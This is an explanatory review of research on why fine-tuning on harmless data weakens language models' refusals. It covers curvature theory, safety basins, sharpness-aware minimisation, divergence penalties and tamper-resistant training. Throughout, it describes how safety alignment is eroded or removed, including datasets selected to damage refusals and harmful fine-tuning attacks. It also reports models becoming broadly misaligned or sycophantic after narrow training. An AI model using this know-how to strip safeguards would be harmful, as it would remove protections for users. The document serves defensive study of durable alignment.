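Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics, weakens a model's refusals. Filtering can keep facts out of a model, but it doesn't explain this effect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, released in February 2026 by Max Springer and colleagues at Princeton University, argues that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training towards the few directions in which safety is fragile. The researchers also identify properties of the loss landscape that could make it possible to test whether robust alignment needs a different landscape.

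### Why harmless training ought to miss

A model with 1.7 billion weights can move in 1.7 billion independent directions. Suppose its refusals depend on only 1,000 of them. An update in a random direction would have, on average, less than a millionth of its squared length in those 1,000 directions, so refusals should hardly change. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the expected damage from a random update of fixed length depends on the average curvature over all directions. That average is tiny if nearly all the directions are flat.

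Real fine-tuning often does far more damage than that, partly because the gradient of a real task isn't random. It is also unclear how small the safety-relevant part of the model is. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% did little. In a model of this size, 3% is 51 million weights, and about 3% of a random update's squared length would fall there, which isn't negligible. The puzzle is serious only if safety depends on far fewer directions.

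### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing dangerous requests. Each skill has a reference set of prompts and ideal answers, and the model's score is the average log-probability it gives to those answers. They assume the aligned model matches the ideal probabilities exactly, so any change in its probabilities counts as a loss. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for that skill.

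The theory applies when three conditions hold at the aligned weights. Together they make up what the researchers call the Alignment Instability Condition.

Low-rank sensitivity means that a small number of directions account for nearly all of $F$, with a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in each. Initial orthogonality means that the first fine-tuning gradient, $g$, has almost no component in those directions. Curvature coupling means that the gradient turns towards them as the weights move. If $H$ is the matrix of curvatures of the fine-tuning loss, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions, this last condition is

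$$\|F^{1/2}\,P\,H g\| \ge \gamma.$$

The factor $F^{1/2}$ weights each movement by how much it affects the skill.

Let $t$ be the training time, which for plain gradient descent is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from the aligned weights $\theta^*$, the path is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The term in $t$ describes straight-line motion, which initial orthogonality keeps out of the sensitive directions. Curvature coupling ensures that the term in $t^2$, which describes the bend in the path, reaches those directions, so the weighted drift is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. The loss is half the square of this drift, so it is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, and halving the coupling divides it by 4. Halving the coupling therefore allows only 41% more training before the bound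 reaches the same value.

The two-weight model, for example, refuses 95.3% of the time at $z = 3$. Let $v$ be the distance moved along the line on which refusals stay the same, and $u$ the distance moved across it, so that $z = 3 + 10.05u$. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-v + 0.2uv$. At the start, its gradient lies entirely along that line. But as $v$ grows, lowering $u$ reduces the loss by more, and $u$ is roughly $-0.1t^2$ after training for time $t$.

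| Training time $t$ | Drift $u$ | Loss by the formula | Actual loss | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 94.0% |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.0228 | 0.0315 | 88.0% |
| 2 | −0.41 | 0.365 | 1.13 | 25.5% |

A developer who tested this model at $t = 0.5$ would probably see nothing wrong. By $t = 2$ most refusals are gone, and the formula gives only a third of the actual loss because it is a local approximation.

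The sampled refusal rate at first falls in proportion to the drift, and so as $t^2$, while the loss grows with the square of the drift, and so as $t^4$.

### Checking the derivation

The published corollary gives the bound as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, up to a constant. This counts the curvature twice, because $\gamma$ already includes it through $F^{1/2}$. The proof in the appendix gives $\gamma^2t^4$. The extra $\lambda$ would be correct if $\gamma$ measured drift without the $F^{1/2}$ weighting, as it does in the paper's informal summary of the theorem, so the corollary probably mixes the two definitions.

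In both versions, the bound grows with the fourth power of training time, but the versions differ in how much a flatter landscape helps. If a developer makes the alignment loss 16 times flatter and the unweighted drift stays the same, then under the corrected formula the model can train for twice as long before the bound reaches a given loss, compared with four times as long under the printed formula.

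The error terms are a more serious problem. The proof leaves an error of order $t^3$, which can be larger than the $t^4$ result when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The bound could therefore be negative, and so uninformative, in the range where it is supposed to hold.

The argument can be partly repaired by assuming that the first gradient has no first-order effect on the safety answers. Their log-probabilities then change in proportion to $t^2$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the square of that change, grows as $t^4$. But its size also depends on how the model's outputs curve along the straight part of the path, which can add to the coupling or cancel it, so a large $\gamma$ alone doesn't guarantee harm.

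Initial orthogonality is also only approximate. Even a slight overlap between the first gradient and the sensitive directions produces drift proportional to $t$, which at first exceeds the $t^2$ drift from curvature. The fourth-power law can hold only after the curvature term exceeds the overlap term and before higher-order terms dominate. The sensitive directions also rotate as the weights move, and the appendix accounts for this with a correction that itself grows as $t^2$. The law holds only if the coupling is large enough to outweigh this correction.

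Springer and colleagues call degradation under their conditions "structurally inevitable". That is too strong, since their theorem covers only a short initial stretch of training. They don't estimate how long that stretch is for any real model, and the degradation over it might be too small to notice.

The fourth-power law also explains less about sudden failures than the paper suggests. The paper cites work in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. Such an early collapse looks more like direct overlap, because a fourth-power curve starts out flatter than the $t^2$ loss that direct overlap would cause. Failures that follow a quiet period, which the paper also cites, fit the curvature account better.

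They similarly overstate their case against defences that remove the sensitive component from fine-tuning updates. If a defence removes it only at the first step, the weights can later curve back into the sensitive directions, as they describe. If it removes the same component at every step, the weights never move in the original sensitive directions, and the drift theorem no longer applies. Safety could still suffer as the sensitive directions rotate, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

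### What the experiments measured

To test for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and built a separate Fisher matrix for each block of weights. A few eigenvalues (the curvatures along a matrix's principal directions) were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. A comparison with another task is more informative. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 100 examples for each of two tasks and found that the sharpest directions held 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for science questions.

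The main experiment fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. It updated all of each model's weights in one set of runs and only small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, adapters | Llama, all weights | Llama, adapters |
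|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| General instructions, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| General instructions, chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
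| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama trained with adapters on summaries or mathematics had a harmfulness score of 1.10, slightly below where it started. The starting model also seems to matter a lot. When all weights could change, training on the same 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to 3.42 and Llama's only to 1.38, although Qwen's learning rate was twice as high.

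Springer and colleagues then asked whether geometry could account for the differences. To compute their overlap score, they compress the change in a block of weights to a vector $x$, using the same random projection, and calculate $x^{\top}Fx$, which is the theory's estimate of the loss without the factor of one half. When all weights could change, the score was clearly higher for the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets than for the harmless ones. There was no such pattern with adapters. They suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture.

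The exception under full fine-tuning is awkward for the theory. The general instructions chosen to do damage are harmless text, but they raised Llama's score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for a random selection from the same collection. This is the closest the experiment comes to the original puzzle, yet the overlap score didn't clearly separate the damaging selection from the harmless datasets. The overlap score worked best on bad financial and medical advice. Springer and colleagues class those datasets as "seemingly benign", but it is unsurprising that training on bad advice makes a model less safe.

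Computing the score requires the fine-tuned weights, although they present it as a way to assess risk before deployment from only the fine-tuning data and the Fisher matrix. A developer can therefore compute it before testing the model for safety, but not before training it. A larger update will also tend to raise the score whatever its direction, and they don't report a comparison that adjusts for the size of the update.

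Springer and colleagues did not measure the fourth-power law directly. They scored each model only once, at the end of training, so they have no curve of harm over time. They also did not report how much the first gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions, and they never computed $\gamma$. A high overlap score at the end is equally compatible with training that moved into the sensitive directions from the first step.

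They say the curvature calculation takes too much compute to be practical. That is true of the full matrix $H$, but computing $\gamma$ requires only the product $Hg$. A researcher can approximate this product by computing the gradient at the aligned weights, taking a tiny step along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the step size. The projection onto the sensitive directions would still be approximate, but the missing measurement looks feasible.

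*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt initial orthogonality in particular. The researchers looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions in which alignment had moved the weights, then kept only the part of later updates that lay in those directions. Keeping these directions rather than random ones made updates from training on mathematics more useful and updates from training on harmful answers more harmful. When the researchers instead removed these directions from an update produced by training on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

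This doesn't refute low-rank sensitivity, because Ponkshe and colleagues defined their directions by past weight changes, not by the Fisher matrix. Safety can also depend on a few directions that matter for everything else. But if it does, we should expect fine-tuning on an ordinary task to move the weights along those directions from the first step, and we could explain much of the damage without curvature.

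### Basins in the loss landscape

An older geometric picture places the aligned model in a basin. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open models in random directions and tested them on 80 harmful prompts. The models kept refusing after small movements, but refusals collapsed abruptly beyond a certain distance. The paper calls the region within that distance a "safety basin".

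Peng and colleagues used this picture to define a score, VISAGE, which averages a model's safety margin over random changes to its weights. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna, another open model, scored 73.3. After each model was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on a larger set of 520 prompts was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. The score had ranked the two models correctly before fine-tuning, and the case for changing the loss landscape depends on predictions of this kind. But the comparison covers only two models, and the difference between them is small compared with how much safety both lost.

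In May 2025, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues) extended the basin idea to mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Peng and colleagues had found a basin only for safety, with other abilities declining gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure used. Pass-or-fail scores show a basin with a flat floor and steep sides, while the likelihood of the right answer changes smoothly throughout. A model can therefore become less sure of its refusals while its pass-or-fail safety score stays flat. The theory of Springer and colleagues uses log-probabilities, so it would reflect that change before any refusal failed.

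Random directions are also a poor guide to training. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction too, and a very small movement along it made every ability collapse. Further training by Qwen's developers followed a path almost as safe as a random one. Training on general instructions left a narrower basin, and training on harmful answers destroyed safety quickly while other scores held up.

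The distances support the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5-7B, safety can withstand random noise with a total length of about 251. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved the weights by at most 3.14, and a run on harmful data moved them by 0.071. Chen and colleagues cite such figures to support the view that fine-tuning within the basin preserves earlier abilities. But in their table, the base model, which has had no safety training, is only 26 units from the aligned one. A model can be well inside the radius of 251 and still not refuse reliably, so direction matters much more than distance.

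They also derive a guarantee that covers every direction, for a model with a little random noise added to its weights. If the noisy model passes 90% of safety tests, a movement of length $r$ leaves it passing at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise on each weight. With their value of 0.003 for $\sigma$, the guarantee falls to 61% at $r = 0.003$ and to 2% at $r = 0.01$. Even the run on harmful data went seven times further than that.

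Larger models have wider basins. Qwen's 0.5-billion-parameter model barely has one, and the basin of the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models resist fine-tuning better. But in the rebound experiments by Ji and colleagues, larger models lost their trained behaviour faster, which is another sign that tolerance of random noise and tolerance of training are different properties.

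Their most useful result for the landscape branch comes from a model with only 127 million weights. They pretrained it twice on the same text, once normally and once with random noise added to the weights at every step, which widened the basin. After identical fine-tuning on instructions, the loss on web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary model and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the model trained with noise. Both models saw the same data, so the change in optimisation reduced the forgetting. But the experiment measured this on general text prediction and did not test refusals.

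### Whether better data could help

The fine-tuning data determines both $g$ and $H$, so choosing different data can change the coupling. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, two selections of 100 harmless examples from the same collection left Llama at 1.76 and 3.70. These results partly contradict their conclusion that better data curation can't fix fragile alignment, and their theory doesn't establish it.

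The theory also takes the aligned weights as given, so it does not explain how the amount, variety or timing of the alignment data shapes $F$. Training clearly can change that curvature. Guo and colleagues found that the sharpest safety directions were about 100 times flatter after alignment, and some defences deliberately increase curvature.

In the two-weight model, if the same fine-tuning starts at $z = 6$, where more alignment training has left the landscape flatter, the drift is unchanged, but the model still refuses 87% of the time at $t = 2$ instead of 25.5%. This fits the *LoX* result on school mathematics. More alignment data works here by changing the landscape, so an argument from curvature can't count against it.

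A weaker version of the claim holds. Nothing in an ordinary fine-tuning loss pulls the weights back once they start to drift, however good the alignment data was, so extra alignment may only postpone the damage. Safety examples mixed into the later training do pull the weights back. In the two-weight model, adding a penalty for departing from the original refusal probability, weighted equally with the fine-tuning loss, keeps refusals above 90% at $t = 2$.

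Peng and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model under much harsher conditions. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate to 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples, the rate stayed at 0.2% and the weights remained inside the safety basin. This data curation worked, but an attacker would leave out the safe examples.

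## Experiments that vary both the alignment data and the optimisation

Most of the experiments so far changed either the alignment data or the way a model trains, but in September 2026 Guo and colleagues changed both. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained one copy of each on 256 more safety examples and another on 10,000. Each example paired a harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-4o. After this training, both copies of each model had an attack success rate of 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the copies on 100 to 5,000 harmless instructions and answers from two public collections, Alpaca and Dolly.

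### What 39 times more alignment data bought

The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples.

| Model and fine-tuning data | No extra alignment | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

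For Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca, 39 times as much alignment data lowered the rate of harmful responses by 26 points. The model refused 40% of harmful requests instead of 14%, a real gain, but it had refused all of them before the fine-tuning. This is the largest of the four gaps, and the others are between 5 and 12 points. In a separate set of Llama runs on random Alpaca examples, the rates were 83.0% and 63.4%, a gap of 20 points.

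The models with 256 extra examples did worse than those with none in all four rows, so comparing 256 with 10,000 overstates the benefit of the larger set. Compared with no extra alignment, the 10,000 examples improved the result by 16 points at best and worsened it by 4 at worst. On StrongReject, another collection of harmful requests, they raised the rate of successful refusals from 45% to 90%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought it back down to 47%.

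The 39-fold ratio also leaves out whatever safety data Meta and Alibaba had already used. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from a pretrained Llama 2 with no safety training. They mixed different numbers of safety examples into its instruction tuning, then fine-tuned it on 52,000 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate was 56% with 1,000 safety examples and 32% with 7,774.

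But those two models already differed before the Alpaca training, at 22% and 3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca added 35 and 29 points respectively, and fine-tuning on dialogue summaries added 27 and 26. More alignment data made the models safer to begin with but hardly changed how much safety they lost during fine-tuning.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to make image classifiers more accurate on new data. Its objective is

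$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta + \rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at that higher point.
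4. Go back to the original weights and take a normal downhill step, using the second gradient.

This needs two gradient computations per step instead of one.

At $z = 3$, the two-weight model refuses 95.3% of the time. With $\rho$ and the step size both set to 0.1, the uphill move lowers refusals to 88.0% and makes the gradient 2.5 times as large. Using that gradient to update the original weights raises refusals to 98.5%, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary step. In a model this simple, the method does the same thing as more alignment training. In a large network, the gradient after the uphill move usually also points in a somewhat different direction.

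Guo and colleagues used adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation that corrects for the scale of the weights, introduced in *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights. The weights (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) then give identical outputs, but the curvature along the second weight is nine times as large at (3, 1/3). ASAM scales the neighbourhood in which it measures sharpness in proportion to the size of each weight, so both settings count as equally sharp.

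They applied ASAM during the harmless fine-tuning and not during alignment, so it flattened the loss on Alpaca rather than the loss on refusals. The curvature account suggests why this could still help for a while. For the plain version of the method, the early part of the training path becomes

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g + \left(\frac{t^2}{2} - \frac{\rho t}{\|g\|}\right)Hg.$$

The term in $\rho$ counteracts the bend that carries the weights into the sensitive directions. It is larger than the bend until $t = 2\rho/\|g\|$ and smaller afterwards. In the earlier two-weight model with a curved fine-tuning loss, setting $\rho$ to 0.5 keeps refusals at 73% at $t = 2$, compared with 25.5% under ordinary training. By $t = 3$, refusals are below 5% even with this setting.

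### More data and gentler training together

Guo and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with ASAM and with low-rank adapters. The attack success rates on Alpaca were:

| Model and alignment examples | Ordinary, 100 | ASAM, 100 | Adapters, 100 | Ordinary, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 | Adapters, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
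| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

After 100 examples, adapters lowered the rate by 49 to 72 points, far more than the larger alignment set did. ASAM worked well for Qwen but rather poorly for Llama. After 5,000 examples, the rate with adapters was higher in every row. The researchers conclude that both methods lose their effect as fine-tuning grows. For ASAM, this is true only of Qwen, because its benefit for Llama was small at 100 examples and about the same at 5,000.

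The last columns also bear directly on whether data and optimisation compete. For Llama after 5,000 examples, the larger alignment set alone lowered the rate by 7 points and ASAM alone by 8, but the two together lowered it by 25. For Qwen, the reductions were 12, 17 and 35 points. With only two random seeds, the exact sizes are uncertain, but nothing here suggests that one makes the other redundant. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* likewise treats fragility from optimisation as complementary to problems in the data, though it addresses noisy preference data and unfamiliar requests, not later fine-tuning.

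It's less clear that either method works by controlling sharpness. Guo and colleagues give no sharpness measurements for models trained with adapters or ASAM. Adapters also preserved general knowledge as well as safety. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama without extra alignment fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples, but only to 68.2% with adapters. Perhaps the adapters simply changed the model less. To rule that out, we'd need to know how well each model learned the new task, which the knowledge tests don't measure.

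A loss of 14 points on MMLU after training on 100 harmless examples is a sign that the training was too aggressive. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that aggressive settings cause much of the safety loss that others attribute to fine-tuning itself. When they fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on Dolly, better settings, such as learning rate and batch size, cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% with no loss of conversational quality. Mixing in safety data cut it to 4.8%. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1% with better settings and to 9.8% with safety data. The gains were smaller on a harder set of adversarial prompts, where better settings cut the rate from 57.5% to 48.9%.

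Kim and colleagues did better still, at 2.7% and 3.1%, by keeping a running average of the weights. They say this retains the original model's safety, but their formula doesn't explain how, because with their recommended averaging weight of 0.25, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps.

Guo and colleagues did their ordinary fine-tuning at the highest learning rate that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama 2, which was clearly the most damaging one in Kim's tests. At a lower learning rate, the benefit of 10,000 alignment examples could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

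### Evidence against gradient conflict

A popular explanation for the damage is that a few examples in a harmless dataset have gradients resembling those of harmful examples. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank the Alpaca examples by this resemblance, then fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that ranked lowest. The attack success rate was still 53% to 71%, so removing the outliers did not prevent the damage.

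The paper describes this as ruling out gradient conflict as the primary cause, which goes a bit far. With the first ranking method, the model given 256 alignment examples ended at 54.2% with low-conflict examples, compared with 83.0% with random ones. That improvement is larger than the one from using 39 times more alignment data. The least conflicting examples in Alpaca may also conflict with safety to some degree, since the ranking is only relative.

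In the same runs, the advantage of the larger alignment set vanished when the later training used low-conflict examples. The rates were 54.2% with 256 alignment examples and 54.6% with 10,000. Under the second ranking method, the larger set did worse, at 70.6% against 61.8%. This result matters more for the proposal about extensive data because it shows that the 26-point gain depends on which hundred harmless examples are used in later training, which a developer cannot control after releasing a model.

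### The routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful content, but that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising it and refusing. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to an internal state, and the state after the last layer determines the next word. On their account, the model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and alignment teaches it to turn those representations into a refusal near the end of the stack.

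The geometric evidence comes from the output matrix of each layer's feed-forward block. After 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness of this matrix in the final layer had risen 11.2-fold on refusals, compared with 1.2-fold on science questions in a comparison model. In the middle layers, sharpness on refusals kept falling.

The researchers then converted the internal state after each layer directly into word scores. In the late layers of the aligned model, words that begin a refusal overtake words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal words' scores still rise, but the compliant words' scores rise earlier and end up higher. This fits the routing account fairly well.

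Their causal test is much weaker. They copied the aligned model's internal state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. But after the final layer, the model only converts that state to word scores, so copying it more or less copies the answer. Transplanting only what the final layer adds, or only its weights, would be more informative.

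The best evidence for the account is how easily refusals return. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it, and Huang and colleagues found that a second alignment goes faster than the first. But Guo and colleagues didn't measure how many examples a model with no safety training would need, so it's hard to say how much of the quick recovery comes from a preserved ability. They also checked for side effects mainly with knowledge and reading tests, which don't show whether the repaired model now refuses harmless requests.

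Refusals partly returned without further training when the researchers made the fine-tuned Llama models begin each answer with an apology. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% with 256 alignment examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% with 10,000. Part of the drop occurs because a sentence that starts with "I'm sorry" usually ends in a refusal. But both models began with the same apology, and the one with more alignment data recovered far more completely. The larger dataset seems to have had a lasting effect that the ordinary test did not detect.

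### Whether alignment makes the landscape flat or sharp

Guo and colleagues measured a hundredfold flattening of the loss landscape after alignment. This could still be consistent with the curvature account, even though that account says safety depends on a few sharp directions. Alignment could lower the curvature in every direction while leaving it concentrated in those few.

Kim and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with a flat landscape. They plotted the loss around Llama 2's chat model and found a narrow, steep surface for harmful prompts and a wide, smooth one for harmless prompts. Adding random noise to the weights also destroyed the model's safety before its general ability. But they looked at larger changes to the weights, while the Fisher matrix describes only the area immediately around them, and the loss can be flat there and still rise steeply a short distance away.

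The floor may also be less flat than it looks. Guo and colleagues define the Fisher matrix properly in their theory, averaging over answers the model itself would give, but their experiments use the empirical Fisher, which takes the gradient on a fixed target answer, here the refusal. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher goes to zero as a model fits its targets, even where the true curvature does not.

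The two-weight model gives an idea of the difference. Along the weight $a$, the two measures are

$$\hat F_{aa} = 100\,(1-p)^2, \qquad F_{aa} = 100\,p(1-p).$$

As $z$ goes from 3 to 6, the empirical Fisher falls about 370-fold but the true value falls only 18-fold. For a confident model of this type, a hundredfold drop in the empirical Fisher corresponds to roughly a tenfold drop in real curvature. The safety prompts also came from the alignment training set, so part of the drop may be due to memorisation. If most of the refusals begin similarly, their gradients will also be similar, which would make the matrix look concentrated in a few directions regardless of the loss landscape.

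The same problem affects the 11.2-fold rise in measured sharpness. Once fine-tuning has made refusals less likely, the loss on the refusal targets rises and their gradients grow, so the increase in sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. But this objection doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, since falling confidence alone should have made them sharper too.

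Kunstner and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher takes no more computation, because one can sample the answer from the model instead of using a fixed target. Computing this estimate on harmful prompts from outside the training set would answer much of the question. The flatness measured so far predicts tamper resistance poorly. Llama with 10,000 extra alignment examples was about 100 times flatter than the original, yet training on 100 Alpaca examples still brought it to 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the original.

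### Penalising divergence from the original model

The person doing the fine-tuning can also use alignment data directly. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of using a small amount of alignment data to preserve alignment. In the main test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to stop it from becoming misaligned on other subjects.

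Mixing those examples into the training data did not help, and even made the model slightly less aligned in general. Giving them extra weight did help, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A penalty on divergence from the original model gave a better trade-off:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on the alignment data, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Preference optimisation with paired good and bad answers did about as well. Two methods that restrict where adapters can move the weights did poorly.

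In a second test, a small model trained on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right began agreeing with users who were wrong. The alignment data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. The penalty was again promising, but removing the component of each update along the alignment gradient worked best. The error bars over six runs were wide.

A reader of the post was understandably surprised that mixing and the penalty performed differently. If the original model writes the alignment answers, training on them is equivalent to applying the penalty, apart from sampling noise. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the answers came from elsewhere, and that some were good only in comparison with a worse alternative. Mixing trains the model to imitate those flawed answers, while the penalty only uses them to compare the model's predictions with those of the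 original model. Results improved when they mixed in a more varied safety dataset instead.

Later evidence suggests that the quality of the examples was the main problem. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B with four harmful datasets. They mixed in 5% ordinary instruction data, about 270 examples, close to the number that had failed before. This reduced broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 19.8% to 4.4%. The rate fell to 1.5% when they excluded refusals and chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

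Kaczér and colleagues' divergence penalty brought the rate to 1.6%, but they computed it on the fine-tuning data itself, so it worked directly against learning the new task. With the penalty, the model couldn't learn arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, scoring 0% on one version where ordinary fine-tuning reached 30%, though it easily learned to answer questions in Faroese. Computing the penalty on separate alignment data, as Azarbal and colleagues did, should interfere less with learning.

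The penalty is hard to classify as a change to the data or to the loss landscape, because it needs alignment data and also changes the landscape. Near the original weights, it adds $\beta F$ to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the alignment data. The loss therefore rises more steeply in the directions where aligned behaviour is sensitive to weight changes, and 300 examples may be enough to identify many of these directions.

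All of these methods, including ASAM and adapters, require control of the fine-tuning, which a developer loses once the weights are public. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the original developer would control only the size of the alignment set. Comparing alignment data with a landscape change that the developer also controls would mean shaping the loss before release. *Antibody* (2026) does this during alignment by training for a flat loss on harmful examples, so that later harmful gradients have less effect.

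## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can simulate harmful fine-tuning before release and train the model to withstand it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for chat models, building on a 2023 method that Henderson and colleagues designed for an older type of language model. The paper's method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), tries to change the loss landscape directly by searching for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

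### Two nested loops

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, the researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trained it to scramble its internal activity on text related to weapons. They then repeated four steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps to bring back the restricted knowledge. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how well the safeguard has survived at several points along the way.
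3. Compute the gradient of that measure at the copy's weights.
4. Discard the copy and use the gradient to update the original weights, together with a second gradient that preserves general ability. This is the outer loop.

The outer loop minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, and the average covers several kinds of run. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard has survived. $L_{\text{retain}}$ combines the loss on harmless text with a penalty for changes in the model's internal activity on that text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between durability and general ability.

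An exact gradient would have to track how a change in the starting weights affects all 64 steps. TAR instead treats the distance the copy moved as fixed. The two-weight model shows why this approximation can work. At $z = 6$ the model refuses 99.8% of the time, so the ordinary alignment gradient is small, and a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises $z$ by only 0.025. One simulated harmful step lowers $z$ to −4.1, where the alignment gradient is large. Applying that gradient to the original weights raises $z$ from 6 to 15.9. The model then refuses 99.7% of the time after one harmful step, but only 1.4% of the time after two.

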